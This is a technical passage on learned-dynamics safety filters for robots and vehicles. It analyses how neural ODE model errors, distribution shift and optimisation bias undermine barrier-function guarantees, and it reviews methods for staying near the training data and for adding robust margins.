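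An error in the input effect is harmful here because the filter has to cancel a drift with an input of uncertain strength. On a floor that does not move, a 10% error would never cause a collision under the continuous-time rule, because the filter would scale every approach speed by a slightly wrong factor and the distance would still shrink exponentially without reaching zero.

An error in the modeled effect of the input generally contributes to ε in proportion to the size of the input. Filters use their largest inputs in emergencies, so a bound on ε measured during gentle driving can be too small in those situations.

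### Falling short of the goal

Model error affects the Lyapunov condition in a similar way. Let x be the position relative to the goal and V = |x|², and suppose the controller makes V decrease at rate β according to the model. The gradient of V has length 2|x|, so for the real system

dV/dt ≤ −β|x|² + 2|x|ε

The right-hand side is negative only while |x| is greater than 2ε/β, and beyond that distance the controller reliably makes progress. Closer in, the error term can exceed the required decrease, because it shrinks in proportion to the distance while the required decrease shrinks with the distance squared. The controller therefore drives the state to within 2ε/β of the goal but is not guaranteed to bring it any closer.

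For the robot that should park half a metre from the wall, with β = 2, the slope of 0.1 metres per second gives a distance of 10 centimetres. The controller uses u = p − 0.5, the real robot moves according to dp/dt = −(p − 0.5) − 0.1, and it stops 40 centimetres from the wall. Here the error only makes parking less accurate, but if the goal were 5 centimetres from the wall, the same error would put the robot 5 centimetres inside the wall.

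Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) allow for such a shortfall in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, where success means ending within a tolerance δ of the goal. They warn that guarantees on safety and stability may no longer hold if the model used in training differs from the one in deployment. They also find that their trained certificate violates its decrease condition on a sparse set of states, and argue that this causes only temporary overshoots. That argument depends on the violating regions being small. An unmodelled slope is present everywhere, including at the goal, so its effect persists.

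### How prediction errors grow

NLBAC and other discrete-time methods use predicted states instead of rates, so the model error first has to pass through the solver. Let q be the distance between the predicted state x̂ and the actual state x. Both start from the same point and receive the same inputs. The difference between them changes at the rate

F̂(x̂) − F(x) = [F̂(x̂) − F̂(x)] + [F̂(x) − F(x)]

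The second bracket is the model error, at most ε. The first arises because the model is now evaluating the rate at the wrong place. It is at most Lq, where L is the Lipschitz constant of F̂, meaning the largest factor by which a change in state can change the rate. Therefore dq/dt ≤ Lq + ε, and starting from q = 0,

q(Δt) ≤ ε(e^(LΔt) − 1)/L

Over a short interval, the bound q is close to εΔt. With ε = 0.1 metres per second, q is about 2 millimetres after 0.02 seconds, whether L is 1 or 5 per second. After a full second, q is 17 centimetres for L = 1 and 2.9 metres for L = 5.

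The bound can be very pessimistic. For the cart with drag, L is 1, even though drag pulls two nearby speeds together. A constant error of 0.1 metres per second squared in the predicted acceleration produces a speed error that never exceeds 0.1 metres per second, but the bound passes 14 metres per second after five seconds.

*SAD-Flower* (2025), a method for planning safe trajectories, bounds the deviation between learned and true trajectories using the same two quantities, L and ε. It lists techniques for estimating them, including automatic differentiation, convex optimisation and Gaussian processes. L is easier to estimate because it is a property of the network F̂. Analysing F̂ is not enough to find ε, which also depends on the unknown F.

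For a relative degree of one, the prediction error enters the discrete barrier condition directly. If the predicted state satisfies h(x̂(k+1)) ≥ (1 − κ)h(x(k)), then the real one satisfies

h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − κ)h(x(k)) − Mq

and h can settle as low as −Mq/κ. With κ = 0.1, an interval of 0.02 seconds and q = 2 millimetres, the robot again ends up 2 centimetres inside the wall. This matches the continuous-time result because κ/Δt is 5 per second.

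A learned barrier may have a steep gradient, which makes M large. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) trains its barrier with a network whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a value the user chooses. The paper shows that random noise in the system can then give h a standard deviation of at most that constant times the noise's effect on the next state. A cap on the slope of h limits the effect of model error in the same way. Scaling h down would not help, however. If h = p/10, the gradient is ten times smaller and h settles at −0.002 instead of −0.02, but that is still 2 centimetres inside the wall.

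### Does a short horizon contain the error?

Zhao and colleagues argue that NLBAC "alleviates the problem of large error propagation" because it predicts only as many steps ahead as the relative degree. The growth formula partly supports this, since errors hardly compound over one to three steps of 0.02 seconds. But a short horizon also gives the input very little time to act, and the constraint depends on the input's effect.

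For the robot with an acceleration command, an input of 1 metre per second squared changes its speed by 0.02 metres per second during one interval, which moves it by 0.4 millimetres in the next. The effect on position is thus about Δt² per unit of input. An error of 0.1 metres per second in the predicted approach rate shifts the predicted position by 2 millimetres per step, as much as an input of 5 metres per second squared.

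Some of this error cancels, because the condition for relative degree two combines three successive values of h:

h(k+2) ≥ (2 − κ₁ − κ₂)h(k+1) − (1 − κ₁)(1 − κ₂)h(k)

Let r₁ and r₂ be the errors in dh/dt during the first and second intervals, as true rate minus predicted rate. The true h(k+1) then differs from the prediction by r₁Δt, and the true h(k+2) by (r₁ + r₂)Δt. Substituting these shows that the error in the whole condition is

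[r₂ − (1 − κ₁ − κ₂)r₁]Δt

With both constants at 0.1, the bracket is r₂ − 0.8r₁. If the error is a constant −0.1 metres per second, the 0.8r₁ term cancels four fifths of r₂, leaving 0.4 millimetres, equivalent to 1 metre per second squared of input. If the error flips from +0.1 to −0.1 metres per second between the two intervals, the two terms add up to 3.6 millimetres, equivalent to 9 metres per second squared.

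The table below shows the same calculation for other relative degrees. The assumptions are an error of up to 0.1 metres per second in dh/dt, intervals of 0.02 seconds, constants of 0.1, and an input that adds directly to the highest derivative of h.

| Relative degree | Effect of one unit of input on h | Input that a constant error can cancel | Input that the worst changing error can cancel | Lowest h under a constant error |
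|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2 cm |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 1 | 9 | −4 cm |
| 3 | 0.000008 | 7.5 | about 860 | −6 cm |

A constant error is therefore manageable. Each extra degree adds 2 centimetres to the intrusion, as long as the actuators can deliver the inputs the condition requires.

Errors that change from step to step affect the individual constraint more than the final position. The second interval of one prediction covers roughly the same period as the first interval of the next, so an error that makes the condition too lenient at one step tends to make it too strict at another. These errors partly average out in the real system, but not in NLBAC's penalty, which counts only violations. Errors that flip sign create false violations at some states and hide real ones at others.

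Shortening the control interval Δt makes this worse. For relative degree two, the worst changing error is equivalent to an input of almost 2ε/Δt, so halving the interval roughly doubles it.

In the car-following task, which has a relative degree of two, the policy's input is limited to between −3 and 3. Full braking therefore shifts the predicted position by only about 0.0012 in the task's units, and a position error of that size can mask this shift. The network also has to learn the whole vector field of ten rates of change for five cars, with no built-in constraint that a car's speed is the rate of change of its position.

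Yet NLBAC finished training on this task with no safety cost, so any errors in its model did no visible harm. The task also leaves a wide margin in front, since the target gap is about four times the minimum. A small safety cost remained on the planar aircraft task, which has a relative degree of three. Either larger model errors or the harder task could explain it.

An engineer can avoid most of the problem by writing dp/dt = v into the model and letting the network learn only the acceleration. An error of 0.1 metres per second squared in the learned acceleration then takes only 0.1 metres per second squared of input to offset, because both affect the position through the same two integrations.

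### Accurate positions from inaccurate rates

Engineers usually test a neural ODE by comparing its predicted states with recorded ones. But a safety filter uses the predicted rates of change of those states, which can have large errors even when the errors in the states are small.

Suppose that a prediction stays within q of the real trajectory, and that the error in the rate changes by at most L per second. (This L is a limit on how quickly the error varies over time, not the Lipschitz constant of F̂.) Let the rate error have size γ at some moment. After s seconds, at least γ − Ls of it still points in the same direction. Over a window of length τ, it therefore changes the state error by at least

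γτ − Lτ²/2

The state error can change by at most 2q, from q on one side to q on the other. It follows that

γ ≤ 2q/τ + Lτ/2

This holds for any window, so the best bound comes from the window that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is τ = 2√(q/L), and the result is

γ ≤ 2√(qL)

With a state error q of 1 millimetre and L = 10 metres per second squared, the rate error can reach 0.2 metres per second. It gets that high only if the state error moves from −1 to +1 millimetre within 0.02 seconds while the rate error climbs steadily from zero. In the middle of a recording, with data on both sides, the limit is √(2qL), or 0.14 metres per second. The larger limit applies to a controller because it always acts at the end of the recording.

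Pan and colleagues use this argument to derive a bound on their drone model's rate error from a bound on its prediction error. Their proof fixes the window at one unit of time, which gives 2q + L/2. They then add a small term because the filter evaluates the learned rate at the true state rather than the predicted one. With the numbers above and time in seconds, 2q + L/2 is about 5 metres per second, 25 times the bound from the best window. The window matters this much because the state error is small while the rate error can change quickly.

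The rate error cannot stay at a peak of 0.2 metres per second, because the state error would soon exceed 1 millimetre. If one long prediction does stay that accurate, the rate error can lower h by only about 2 millimetres in the robot and wall example. But with a relative degree of two, the condition contains the rate of change of this error, so the filter may require up to 10 metres per second squared too much or too little braking for a few hundredths of a second.

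A small state error gives less assurance of safety if it applies only to one-step predictions. If every 0.02-second prediction is off by 1 millimetre in the same direction, the model has a steady rate error of 0.05 metres per second. With α = 5, this rate error puts the robot 1 centimetre inside the wall.

A brief error can also become a lasting one when the robot slows down. A learned vector field might have a ripple, with a rate that is 0.1 metres per second too high at one place, 0.1 too low five centimetres further on, and so on. A robot that crosses this region at 1 metre per second meets ten ripples every second, and the errors nearly cancel. Over a ten-step rollout of 0.2 seconds, the model predicts its position to within half a centimetre. A robot that creeps up to a wall under a barrier condition stays at one point of the ripple. If the error there has the wrong sign, the robot can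 end up as much as 2 centimetres inside the wall over the same 0.2 seconds. Barrier conditions slow a system down near the boundary, so a test at normal speed can miss the errors that matter there.

In trained models too, more accurate states can come with less accurate rates. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) compared neural ODEs trained on short and long rollouts. Those trained on long rollouts predicted trajectories better, although their vector fields were less accurate. Across all its experiments, they also had smaller errors in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the vector field. Which of two such models is better depends on whether the controller uses states, rates or the Jacobian, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to rank them.

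### How far the filter's input can drift

The derivations so far assume that the controller satisfies the learned constraint, and examine what happens to h. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* examines how much model error changes the input itself. Its Theorem 6 compares the filter's next input with the one the same filter would compute if it had the true dynamics, controller and barrier.

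This filter chooses a correction v to the rate at which the input changes. With a single constraint, it looks for the smallest v that satisfies a · v ≥ b. The vector a describes how strongly each input acts on the barrier condition. It is the gradient of h multiplied by the input Jacobian ∂F̂/∂u. The number b is the improvement that the condition still needs. If b is positive, the solution is

v = ba/‖a‖²

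and otherwise v is zero. The theorem states that the two inputs differ after one step by at most Δt times the sum of five terms. Each is an error multiplied by a factor:

| Error | Factor |
|---|---|
| Slope of the ordinary controller, ∂π/∂x | The fastest rate at which the state can change |
| Vector field, F̂ | How strongly the controller reacts to the state |
| Output of the controller, π | α_φ/2, half the gain that makes the input follow the controller |
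| Required improvement, b | A/σ² |
| Effect of the input, a | B/σ² + 2A²B/σ⁴ |

Here A is the largest possible length of a, B is the largest b, and σ is the smallest possible length of a.

The first three terms concern φ, the change that the ordinary controller would make. They affect the input even when the filter has nothing to correct. Since φ contains the product of ∂π/∂x and F̂, an error in either factor changes φ. A controller that imitates an expert's actions well can still have the wrong slope ∂π/∂x between the recorded states.

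The last two terms come from the constraint. The error in b includes the model error ε times the gradient of the extended barrier, much like the term Mε at the start of this section. It also includes the error in that gradient. Because the extended barrier contains F̂, its gradient contains ∂F̂/∂x, so the filter also depends on the model's derivatives with respect to the state.

*When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) shows that a model can fit the rates well and still get those derivatives wrong. On the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, neural ODEs trained only to match rates learned the vector field about as accurately as those also trained to match its Jacobian, but got the long-run statistics of the motion wrong. The study did not include a safety filter.

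For the vector a, the bound is the sum of two products: the error in the input Jacobian times the length of the barrier's gradient, and the error in the barrier's gradient times the size of the true input Jacobian. It does not include the accuracy of predicted states. For example, the cart model that reversed the motor's effect fits its log perfectly but would give the vector a the wrong sign. Vamsi and colleagues cite this part of the bound as their reason for measuring the input Jacobian directly.

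### The authority of the input

The number σ measures how strongly the inputs affect the barrier in the worst case. When the vector a is short, a large input change has little effect on the barrier, so the filter has to make large corrections and small errors in this vector matter more.

For a single input with effect a and a required improvement of b = 1, the filter applies a correction of b/a, using the model's estimate of a. If the true a is 1 and the estimate is 1.1, the correction is 0.91 instead of 1. If the true a is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.2, the correction is 5 instead of 10. The error in a is 0.1 both times, but the error in the correction rises from 0.09 to 5. If the estimate were 0.1 too low instead, the input's modeled effect in the second case would be zero.

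The theorem's bound grows even faster, as 1/σ⁴, because of how the proof splits the formula for v. The proof writes v as the number b/‖a‖² times the vector a and bounds the error in each separately. The fourth power comes from the error in 1/‖a‖², because subtracting two such fractions puts the product of both squared lengths in the denominator.

The filter itself is less sensitive than that. For any two nonzero vectors a and c,

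‖a/‖a‖² − c/‖c‖²‖ = ‖a − c‖/(‖a‖‖c‖)

as one can check by squaring both sides. The right-hand side is at most the error in a divided by σ². Using this identity in the proof replaces the theorem's last factor by B/σ², and the factor for b by 1/σ. With A = B = 1 and σ = 0.1, the factor for errors in a falls from 20,100 to 100. The inverse fourth power therefore belongs to the proof and not to the filter. Either way, the bound becomes useless as σ approaches zero.

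### The failure at 6 metres per second

The racing filter fails at 6 metres per second because it loses this authority. Vamsi and colleagues designed it for driving below the tyres' grip limit, where the plan requires more than 90% of the available grip in only 4 to 5% of steps. Once the front tyres saturate, the effect of steering on the wall barrier changes sign.

A quantity that changes continuously from positive to negative must pass through zero. Near zero, steering has almost no immediate effect on the barrier, σ collapses, and the correction the formula gives becomes enormous. Past zero, the constraint indicates a turn towards the wall, and the filter steers the car into it.

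That may even be the right answer for the next instant. For example, easing the steering can restore some grip to a sliding tyre. But a filter that predicts only one step ahead cannot compare that brief gain with where the car will be half a second later.

Vamsi and colleagues say that the σ⁻⁴ term anticipates this failure. The theorem does identify the loss of authority as a warning sign, but the failure need not come from model error. The theorem compares the learned filter with an ideal filter of the same design. If the effect of steering also reverses on real tyres, the ideal filter would meet the same reversed slope and could steer into the same wall. A more accurate neural ODE would then reproduce the mistake more closely. This fits the view of Vamsi and colleagues that the remedy is a filter that plans further ahead, not a better barrier.

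### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem 6 covers only one step from a shared starting point. After that step, the two filters would have slightly different states and inputs, and the theorem does not cover how the gap grows. The factor Δt also makes the bound look smaller than it is, because at 0.02 seconds per step the filter makes fifty such errors every second, and they add up if they all point the same way.

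The theorem also covers only one constraint, without actuator limits or slack, whereas the racing car's filter has several constraints, actuator limits and slack. The filter's solution still changes continuously with the model, but σ no longer determines how fast. The relevant constant depends on which constraints are active and can jump when that set changes, for instance when the car comes within range of a second obstacle. The paper does not claim that its explicit constants apply to this filter.

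Finally, the theorem uses the largest errors anywhere in the operating region, whereas the 8.4% error in the racing model's input Jacobian is a median. Half of the tested states had larger errors, and those may be the states where the filter matters most. To calculate a number from the theorem for a real car, an engineer would need bounds on the worst errors in F̂, its derivatives and the learned barrier, over every state and input the filter might produce.

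## What happens when the controller leaves the training data?

The model error ε bounds the difference between F and F̂ wherever the system goes, but an engineer can measure that difference only where there are data. Suppose the robot's log covers distances of 1 to 2 metres from the wall, where the floor's slope adds 0.1 metres per second to the robot's velocity towards the wall. The neural ODE learns this exactly, so its measured error is zero. Closer to the wall, the floor is steeper and adds 0.3 metres per second. With α = 5 per second, the filter lets the robot end up 4 centimetres inside the wall.

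More data from the same stretch of floor would not help. If F changes by at most L_F per unit of distance, and F̂ by at most L_F̂, the error at a distance r from the nearest sample is at most

ε + (L_F + L_F̂)r

where r counts differences in the input as well as the state. An engineer can bound L_F̂ by analysing the network, but L_F belongs to the unknown system, and a step in the floor would make it infinite.

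A measured bound on model error can fail for four reasons. The policy changes as it learns, the safety filter steers the system into unfamiliar states, and physical conditions change. Optimisation also tends to select inputs whose safety the model overestimates, which can do harm even where data are plentiful.

### A different policy meets different errors

A model can be accurate for the policy that produced its data and poor for another. The surgical robot of Hu and colleagues gives a striking example. Their neural ODE learns each task from 100 demonstrations. They then run three policies in simulation and record the largest error in the predicted rate of change during each run. Without a safety filter, the averages over four tasks with cylindrical no-go zones fall in these ranges:

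| Policy | Relation to the demonstrations | Largest rate error |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | Imitates them | 0.005 to 0.006 |
| DEX | Reinforcement learning guided by them | 0.007 to 0.031 |
| Lyapunov path follower | Does not learn from them | 1.2 to 1.6 |

On each task, the error is roughly 200 to 300 times larger for the path follower than for the diffusion policy. Hu and colleagues do not explain the gap. The path follower may visit poses the training data does not cover, or give larger or more abrupt commands at poses the data covers. Either way, an error bound measured with the diffusion policy would not hold for the path follower.

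NLBAC has a milder version of this problem throughout training. Each policy update can take the system into states that no earlier policy reached. The replay buffer has no data from those states until the system visits them, so the model has to extrapolate on the first visit. Retraining corrects the model afterwards, which is too late if the first visit ends in a crash.

### The filter creates unfamiliar situations

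A careful demonstrator rarely gets close to danger, so a safety filter often has to act where data are scarce.

Hu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tested the two learned policies on four tasks with two shapes of no-go zone, with and without the filter, which gives 16 comparisons. In 14 of them, the largest rate error was higher with the filter. It rose from 0.0066 to 0.0263 for DEX on a needle-reaching task with a cylindrical zone, and elevenfold, from 0.0059 to 0.0657, for the diffusion policy on a peg-transfer task with a spherical zone.

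For the path follower, the error fell in all eight comparisons. That policy was already far outside the model's accurate range, so the filter may have brought it closer to the demonstrations or just slowed it down. The results table does not show which states caused the errors, so it can't establish which explanation is right.

The racing model from *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* is less exposed to this problem because its random training inputs include many swerves and hard stops that a sensible driver would avoid.

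### The physical system changes

A new payload, a gust of wind or a wet road is harder to detect, because every state and input can still resemble the training data. On a wet road, for example, a car may enter a bend at the same speed and steering angle as in the training data but turn less sharply.

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* includes a small test of such a change. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues trained all their networks at a tyre friction coefficient of 1.0. They then lowered the simulated car's friction without retraining and ran it at 4 metres per second on 16 new layouts:

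| Friction | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, with filter | Reached goal, planner alone | Reached goal, with filter | Steps with slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 1.4% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 1.0% |

The filter helped in both conditions, but 16 layouts are too few for a firm conclusion. The paper reports p = 0.07 for the safety difference at 0.70. An exact paired test gives this value only if the filtered car's one unsafe run was on a layout where the planner alone stayed safe. In that case, the filter did better on seven layouts and worse on one. At 0.85, it did better on three and worse on none, which gives p = 0.25. One unsafe run in 16 is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. The test suggests that the filter remains useful when its model has the wrong friction, but not that the filtered car is safe.

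The filter also limits the predicted sideways acceleration to 80% of the grip at friction 1.0, or 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, and this margin may explain part of the result. Tyres can still deliver that much acceleration at a friction of 0.85, but not at 0.70. Repeating the test without this limit would show how much it contributes.

The filter also had to relax its barrier condition, by adding slack, more often than at the original friction, where slack was active on 0.16% of steps. Slack cannot absorb the model error, although Vamsi and colleagues say it does. The filter calculates slack with the model for friction 1.0, so slack appears when the car is in a state where, even according to that model, no available input is adequate. If the model wrongly predicts that an input is sufficient, slack stays at zero. Slack is also a poor measure of model error, because it was less frequent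 at friction 0.70 than at 0.85, even though the model was less accurate at 0.70.

Another approach is to prepare for several conditions in advance. *LBA-CBF* (2026) keeps a bank of candidate dynamics models and, at every control step, compares their predictions with what the system did over a recent window. It selects the models that plausibly fit this window and chooses an input that satisfies the barrier condition for all of them. When conditions change, the old conditions stop affecting the choice once their data has left the window, which takes half a second for a window of 25 steps of 0.02 seconds each. The method depends on the bank containing a model close to the new conditions.

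### Optimisation favours the model's mistakes

Suppose a controller scores 100 candidate inputs for safety and picks the best. All 100 are in fact equally safe, but each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The winner is then simply the input with the largest error in its favour. The probability that all 100 errors are below some value z is

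Φ(z)¹⁰⁰

where Φ(z) is the probability that a single error is below z. This reaches one half at z = 2.46, and the average of the largest error is 2.51. The chosen input is thus overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations. With 10 candidates the figure is 1.5, and with 1,000 it is 3.2.

If the error in the predicted speed towards the wall has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, the robot approaches about 0.25 metres per second faster than predicted. A test on randomly chosen inputs would not reveal this, because the errors average zero across all the candidates.

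Real differences in safety reduce the effect. If the candidates' true safety also varies, with standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ, the average overestimate for the best of 100 is

2.5σ²/√(σ² + τ²)

With τ = σ it falls to 1.8σ, and with τ = 3σ it falls to 0.8σ. Correlated errors also reduce it. A smooth network makes similar errors for similar inputs, so 100 nearby candidates behave like far fewer independent ones.

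A pass-or-fail constraint has the same weakness. Suppose all 100 inputs are unsafe, each by two standard deviations of the model's error. Each has a 2.3% chance of appearing safe, but the chance that at least one does is 90%. A planner that searches for any input that appears safe will usually find one of these unsafe inputs and use it.

A safety filter based on a quadratic program also favours inputs whose effect the model overestimates, even though it does not sample candidates. Suppose two actuators each have a true effect of 1 on the barrier, and the model estimates 1.2 and 0.8, which is right on average. The filter relies more on the actuator that looks stronger, so to gain an improvement of 1 it applies corrections of 0.58 and 0.38, but the true improvement is only 0.96.

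Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, call this kind of failure "model exploitation". Their planner used a learned model to pick the best of 1,024 or 8,000 random actions. It rarely completed its tasks without a constraint to keep it near the training data.

### Staying close to the demonstrations

One remedy is to treat unfamiliar states as if they were obstacles. Hu and colleagues do this with a second barrier function,

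b(s) = d² − (distance from s to the nearest demonstrated state)²

which is positive within a distance d of the demonstrations. The filter enforces it alongside the barrier for the no-go zone. If r is the distance to the nearest demonstrated state, the condition limits how fast r may grow:

dr/dt ≤ γ(d² − r²)/(2r)

With γ = 5 per second and d = 0.5, the value in their experiments, r may grow at up to 0.56 per second when r = 0.4, but only up to 0.05 per second when r = 0.49.

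This barrier was probably too loose to restrict the controller much. The distance combines position and orientation. If those are in metres and radians, a d of 0.5 lets the tool move half a metre or turn 29 degrees away from the nearest demonstration. Two of the test paths in the same paper are only 0.30 and 0.35 metres long. The distance also does not include the input, so an extreme command at a pose close to a demonstration satisfies the condition.

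The full filter did reduce collisions. In simulation, DEX entered the no-go zone in 50% to 98% of runs without the filter, depending on the task and the zone's shape, and in none with it. With the filter, the other two policies still had collisions in nine of their sixteen settings, in up to 18% of runs. On a real surgical robot, DEX entered the zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none with it. However, no experiment removed only the barrier around the demonstrations, so these results do not show what that barrier contributed.

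Such a barrier also relies on F̂, the model whose errors it is meant to guard against. Near the demonstrations, F̂ should be accurate enough to keep the system there. If a gust pushes the system away from them, the filter has to plan the return using F̂'s predictions in the region where the system was not supposed to go.

### Familiar now, unfamiliar later

Requiring every action to meet a minimum data density, meaning how common the state and action are in the training data, can still let a controller leave that data. Suppose the minimum is 0.05. One action has a density of 0.2 but leads to a state where no action has a density above 0.01. Another has a density of only 0.1, but the controller can then stay at 0.1 indefinitely. Both actions meet the minimum, but after the first, the controller can't avoid falling below it.

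Kang and colleagues replace the density with a function that looks ahead:

G(s, a) = min over future actions of the largest −log P(sₜ, aₜ)

P is the data density, so −log P is large where data are scarce. G is the largest value of −log P that the controller will meet if it takes action a and then stays as close to the data as it can. In the example, G is 4.6 for the first action and 2.3 for the second. A minimum density of 0.05 limits G to 3.0, so only the second action passes.

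Kang and colleagues call G a Lyapunov density model because some action can always keep it from rising, much as some input can always make a control Lyapunov function decrease. They compute it by starting from −log P and repeatedly applying

G(s, a) ← max{−log P(s, a), min G(s′, a′) over the next action a′}

where s′ is the next state. Each round carries a warning about scarce data one step further back.

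Applying the density limit to a longer plan does not solve the problem. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a dataset in which the data become scarce just beyond that horizon. Even a planner with perfect knowledge of the dynamics and the density then ends up where data are scarce.

They also show that a controller cannot always keep a system where training data are plentiful. One of their examples is a system that spirals outwards unless a controller holds it back. If the data come from random inputs centred on zero, they are densest for small inputs, which can hold the system only near the centre. If the data come from a noisy stabilising controller, the system can stay within a much larger region.

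Kang and colleagues tested the method on a hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated patient who needs insulin. Their dynamics model is a plain network that predicts the next state, not a neural ODE. When each method used its best limit, the planner with the Lyapunov density model earned more reward on all three tasks than planners limited by density or by disagreement within an ensemble. The hopping robot fell over when the limit was too loose and stood still when it was too strict.

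For the hopper and the lander, Kang and colleagues manually assigned a low density to states where a run had ended early, and trained G on these labels. The density baseline used the density network's own output. Some of G's advantage over the baseline may therefore come from information about failures instead of from looking ahead.

### A barrier learned from safe examples

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to camera images. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and a neural ODE learns how the latent state changes. Because the neural ODE is control-affine, the safety filter is still a quadratic program. The whole calculation takes less than 5 milliseconds per step.

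The training data contain only safe runs, so Castañeda and colleagues create substitutes for the missing unsafe examples. They first train a network to estimate how likely the demonstrator was to choose each action in a given state. They then draw random actions, keep the unlikely ones, and use the neural ODE to predict where each would lead after one step. Finally, they train the barrier network to be positive at demonstrated states and negative at these predicted ones, and to satisfy the barrier condition for the recorded actions.

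This method uses the neural ODE on unfamiliar actions, where it is least reliable. Predicting only one step ahead limits the effect of model error, but an error can still put the edge of the familiar region in the wrong place.

In the first of two simulated tests, a robot crosses a room with a square obstacle in the middle. In the second, a car has to follow a corridor with four right-angled turns, but its original controller only drives straight. The table shows the percentage of time spent in collision or, for the robot, outside the room. For the alternatives, it gives the result for the best of three thresholds.

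| Controller | Robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 46.72% | 81.00% |
| Learned barrier | 0.28% | 1.56% |
| Limit on action density | 2.48% | 8.78% |
| Limit on ensemble disagreement | 42.88% | 78.60% |

The learned barrier also changed the original commands less than the density limit did at its best threshold. These results cover 20 runs per task and measure time in collision, not the number of crashes. The car still spent 1.56% of its time against a wall, which is 0.78 seconds in a 50-second run.

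The ensemble's poor result may be due more to its fallback than to any weakness of disagreement as a warning sign. Both alternatives tried 200 random actions and, if none was acceptable, used the original command unfiltered. In the driving test, the strictest limit on disagreement changed the commands least, which suggests that the search often failed and the filter fell back on the original command.

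Castañeda and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee that the system stays near the data, because training encourages the barrier conditions only at a finite set of points. The method also uses closeness to the data as a substitute for safety. This works here because the demonstrations avoid collisions, but the filter would block a safe route that nobody had demonstrated.

### Is a familiar state a well-modelled one?

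All these methods assume that the model is accurate where data are plentiful, which is not always true. Even dense data from one feedback controller may not show how the inputs affect the system. A network can also smooth over a sudden change, such as the moment a tool touches tissue, however many examples it has. Conversely, a model with the right physical structure may be accurate where it has no data, such as on an unvisited stretch of floor. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that closeness to the data does not guarantee accuracy. When they analyse planning under a density limit, they assume that the error is at most a constant divided by the density.

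Measuring the density of states and actions together answers part of the objection. If a log contains only gentle braking at a given speed, hard braking at that speed has a low density, even though the speed appears in the log. The distance used by Hu and colleagues would not show this.

A more direct approach is to estimate the model's uncertainty instead of the density. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) does this for a discrete-time model of camera images, not a neural ODE. In one of its examples, the training data contain no examples of a car entering a certain forbidden area. When a planned route enters that area, the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place elsewhere. A density check on the predicted state would miss this error because the state looks ordinary.

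Their method checks the transition instead. Several networks predict the next latent state, each as a probability distribution, and the uncertainty is

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H is entropy, a measure of spread. If all the networks predict the same wide spread because the outcome is random, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If each network is confident but they disagree, the first term is larger and u is high. This separates ignorance, which more data could cure, from randomness, which they could not.

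Seo and colleagues set the limit on u with conformal prediction, using held-out runs to find a value that familiar transitions will stay below with a chosen probability. They treat anything above the limit as a failure and, like Kang and colleagues, look ahead for actions that avoid it. If the proposed action leads too close to failure, a fallback policy takes over. They tested this filter in simulation and on a robot arm, including a game of Jenga with a human operator, and report that it detected risks early and proposed safe alternatives.

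The conformal threshold limits false alarms, but it does not guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar transition. The networks can also make the same wrong prediction because they learn from the same data. Both kinds of check miss a change in friction, since the states and actions remain common in the old data and the networks may all predict what would have happened before the change. To detect such a change, a controller has to compare predictions with outcomes, as *LBA-CBF* does.

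### Deliberate disturbances

Random noise often cancels out, but an adversary who knows the barrier function h can make every error push the system towards the edge of the safe set. The worst-case bounds on h are then no longer pessimistic.

A search found no tests of adversarial state disturbances against constraints built on a neural ODE. Related work studies attacks on other parts of the system. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) considers small changes to a state that turn a safe trajectory into an unsafe one, and proposes a detector that hands control to a recovery policy. *GUARDIAN* (2026) designs a safety filter against attacks on the perception model, which estimates the state from sensor readings. A filter built on a neural ODE would also be vulnerable to these attacks, because even a perfect F̂ gives the wrong prediction when it starts from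 the wrong state.

*LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) comes closer to a worst-case test of the dynamics. Yu and Fan train a function to estimate how much total effort a disturbance would need to make the system fail from a given state. Their filter is designed to withstand any disturbance whose total effort stays within a set limit, whether it is one hard shove or a long, gentle push. They tested it in simulation and on a four-legged robot and quadrotors.

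Data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training log, would pose a different problem for methods that keep a system near its data. False samples could distort F̂ and also make a dangerous region appear well sampled. A density limit would then allow the controller to enter that region, and the models in an ensemble trained on the same log might all predict that it was safe.

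## Can safety margins absorb the model error?

If the model may be wrong by up to ε, the filter can demand more than the barrier condition requires:

∇h · F̂(x, u) ≥ −αh + ‖∇h‖ε

The extra term is a robust margin. The model error changes dh/dt by at most ‖∇h‖ε, so the real system still satisfies the original condition, dh/dt ≥ −αh, and the original proof of forward invariance applies.

For the robot on the slope, with α = 5 per second and ε = 0.1 metres per second, the speed limit becomes u ≤ 5p − 0.1. The slope adds back the 0.1, so the real robot follows dp/dt = −5p and never touches the wall. The discrete condition works the same way, with an extra Mq on its right-hand side.

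### What a margin costs

On a level floor, the same robot would needlessly stop 2 centimetres short of the wall. If the slope ran the other way, it would stop 4 centimetres short.

A margin of a few centimetres hardly matters, but an engineer without data has to guess ε, and has to guess high to be safe. With ε = 1 metre per second, the robot on the 0.1 slope stops 18 centimetres from the wall, too far away to reach a charging socket on it.

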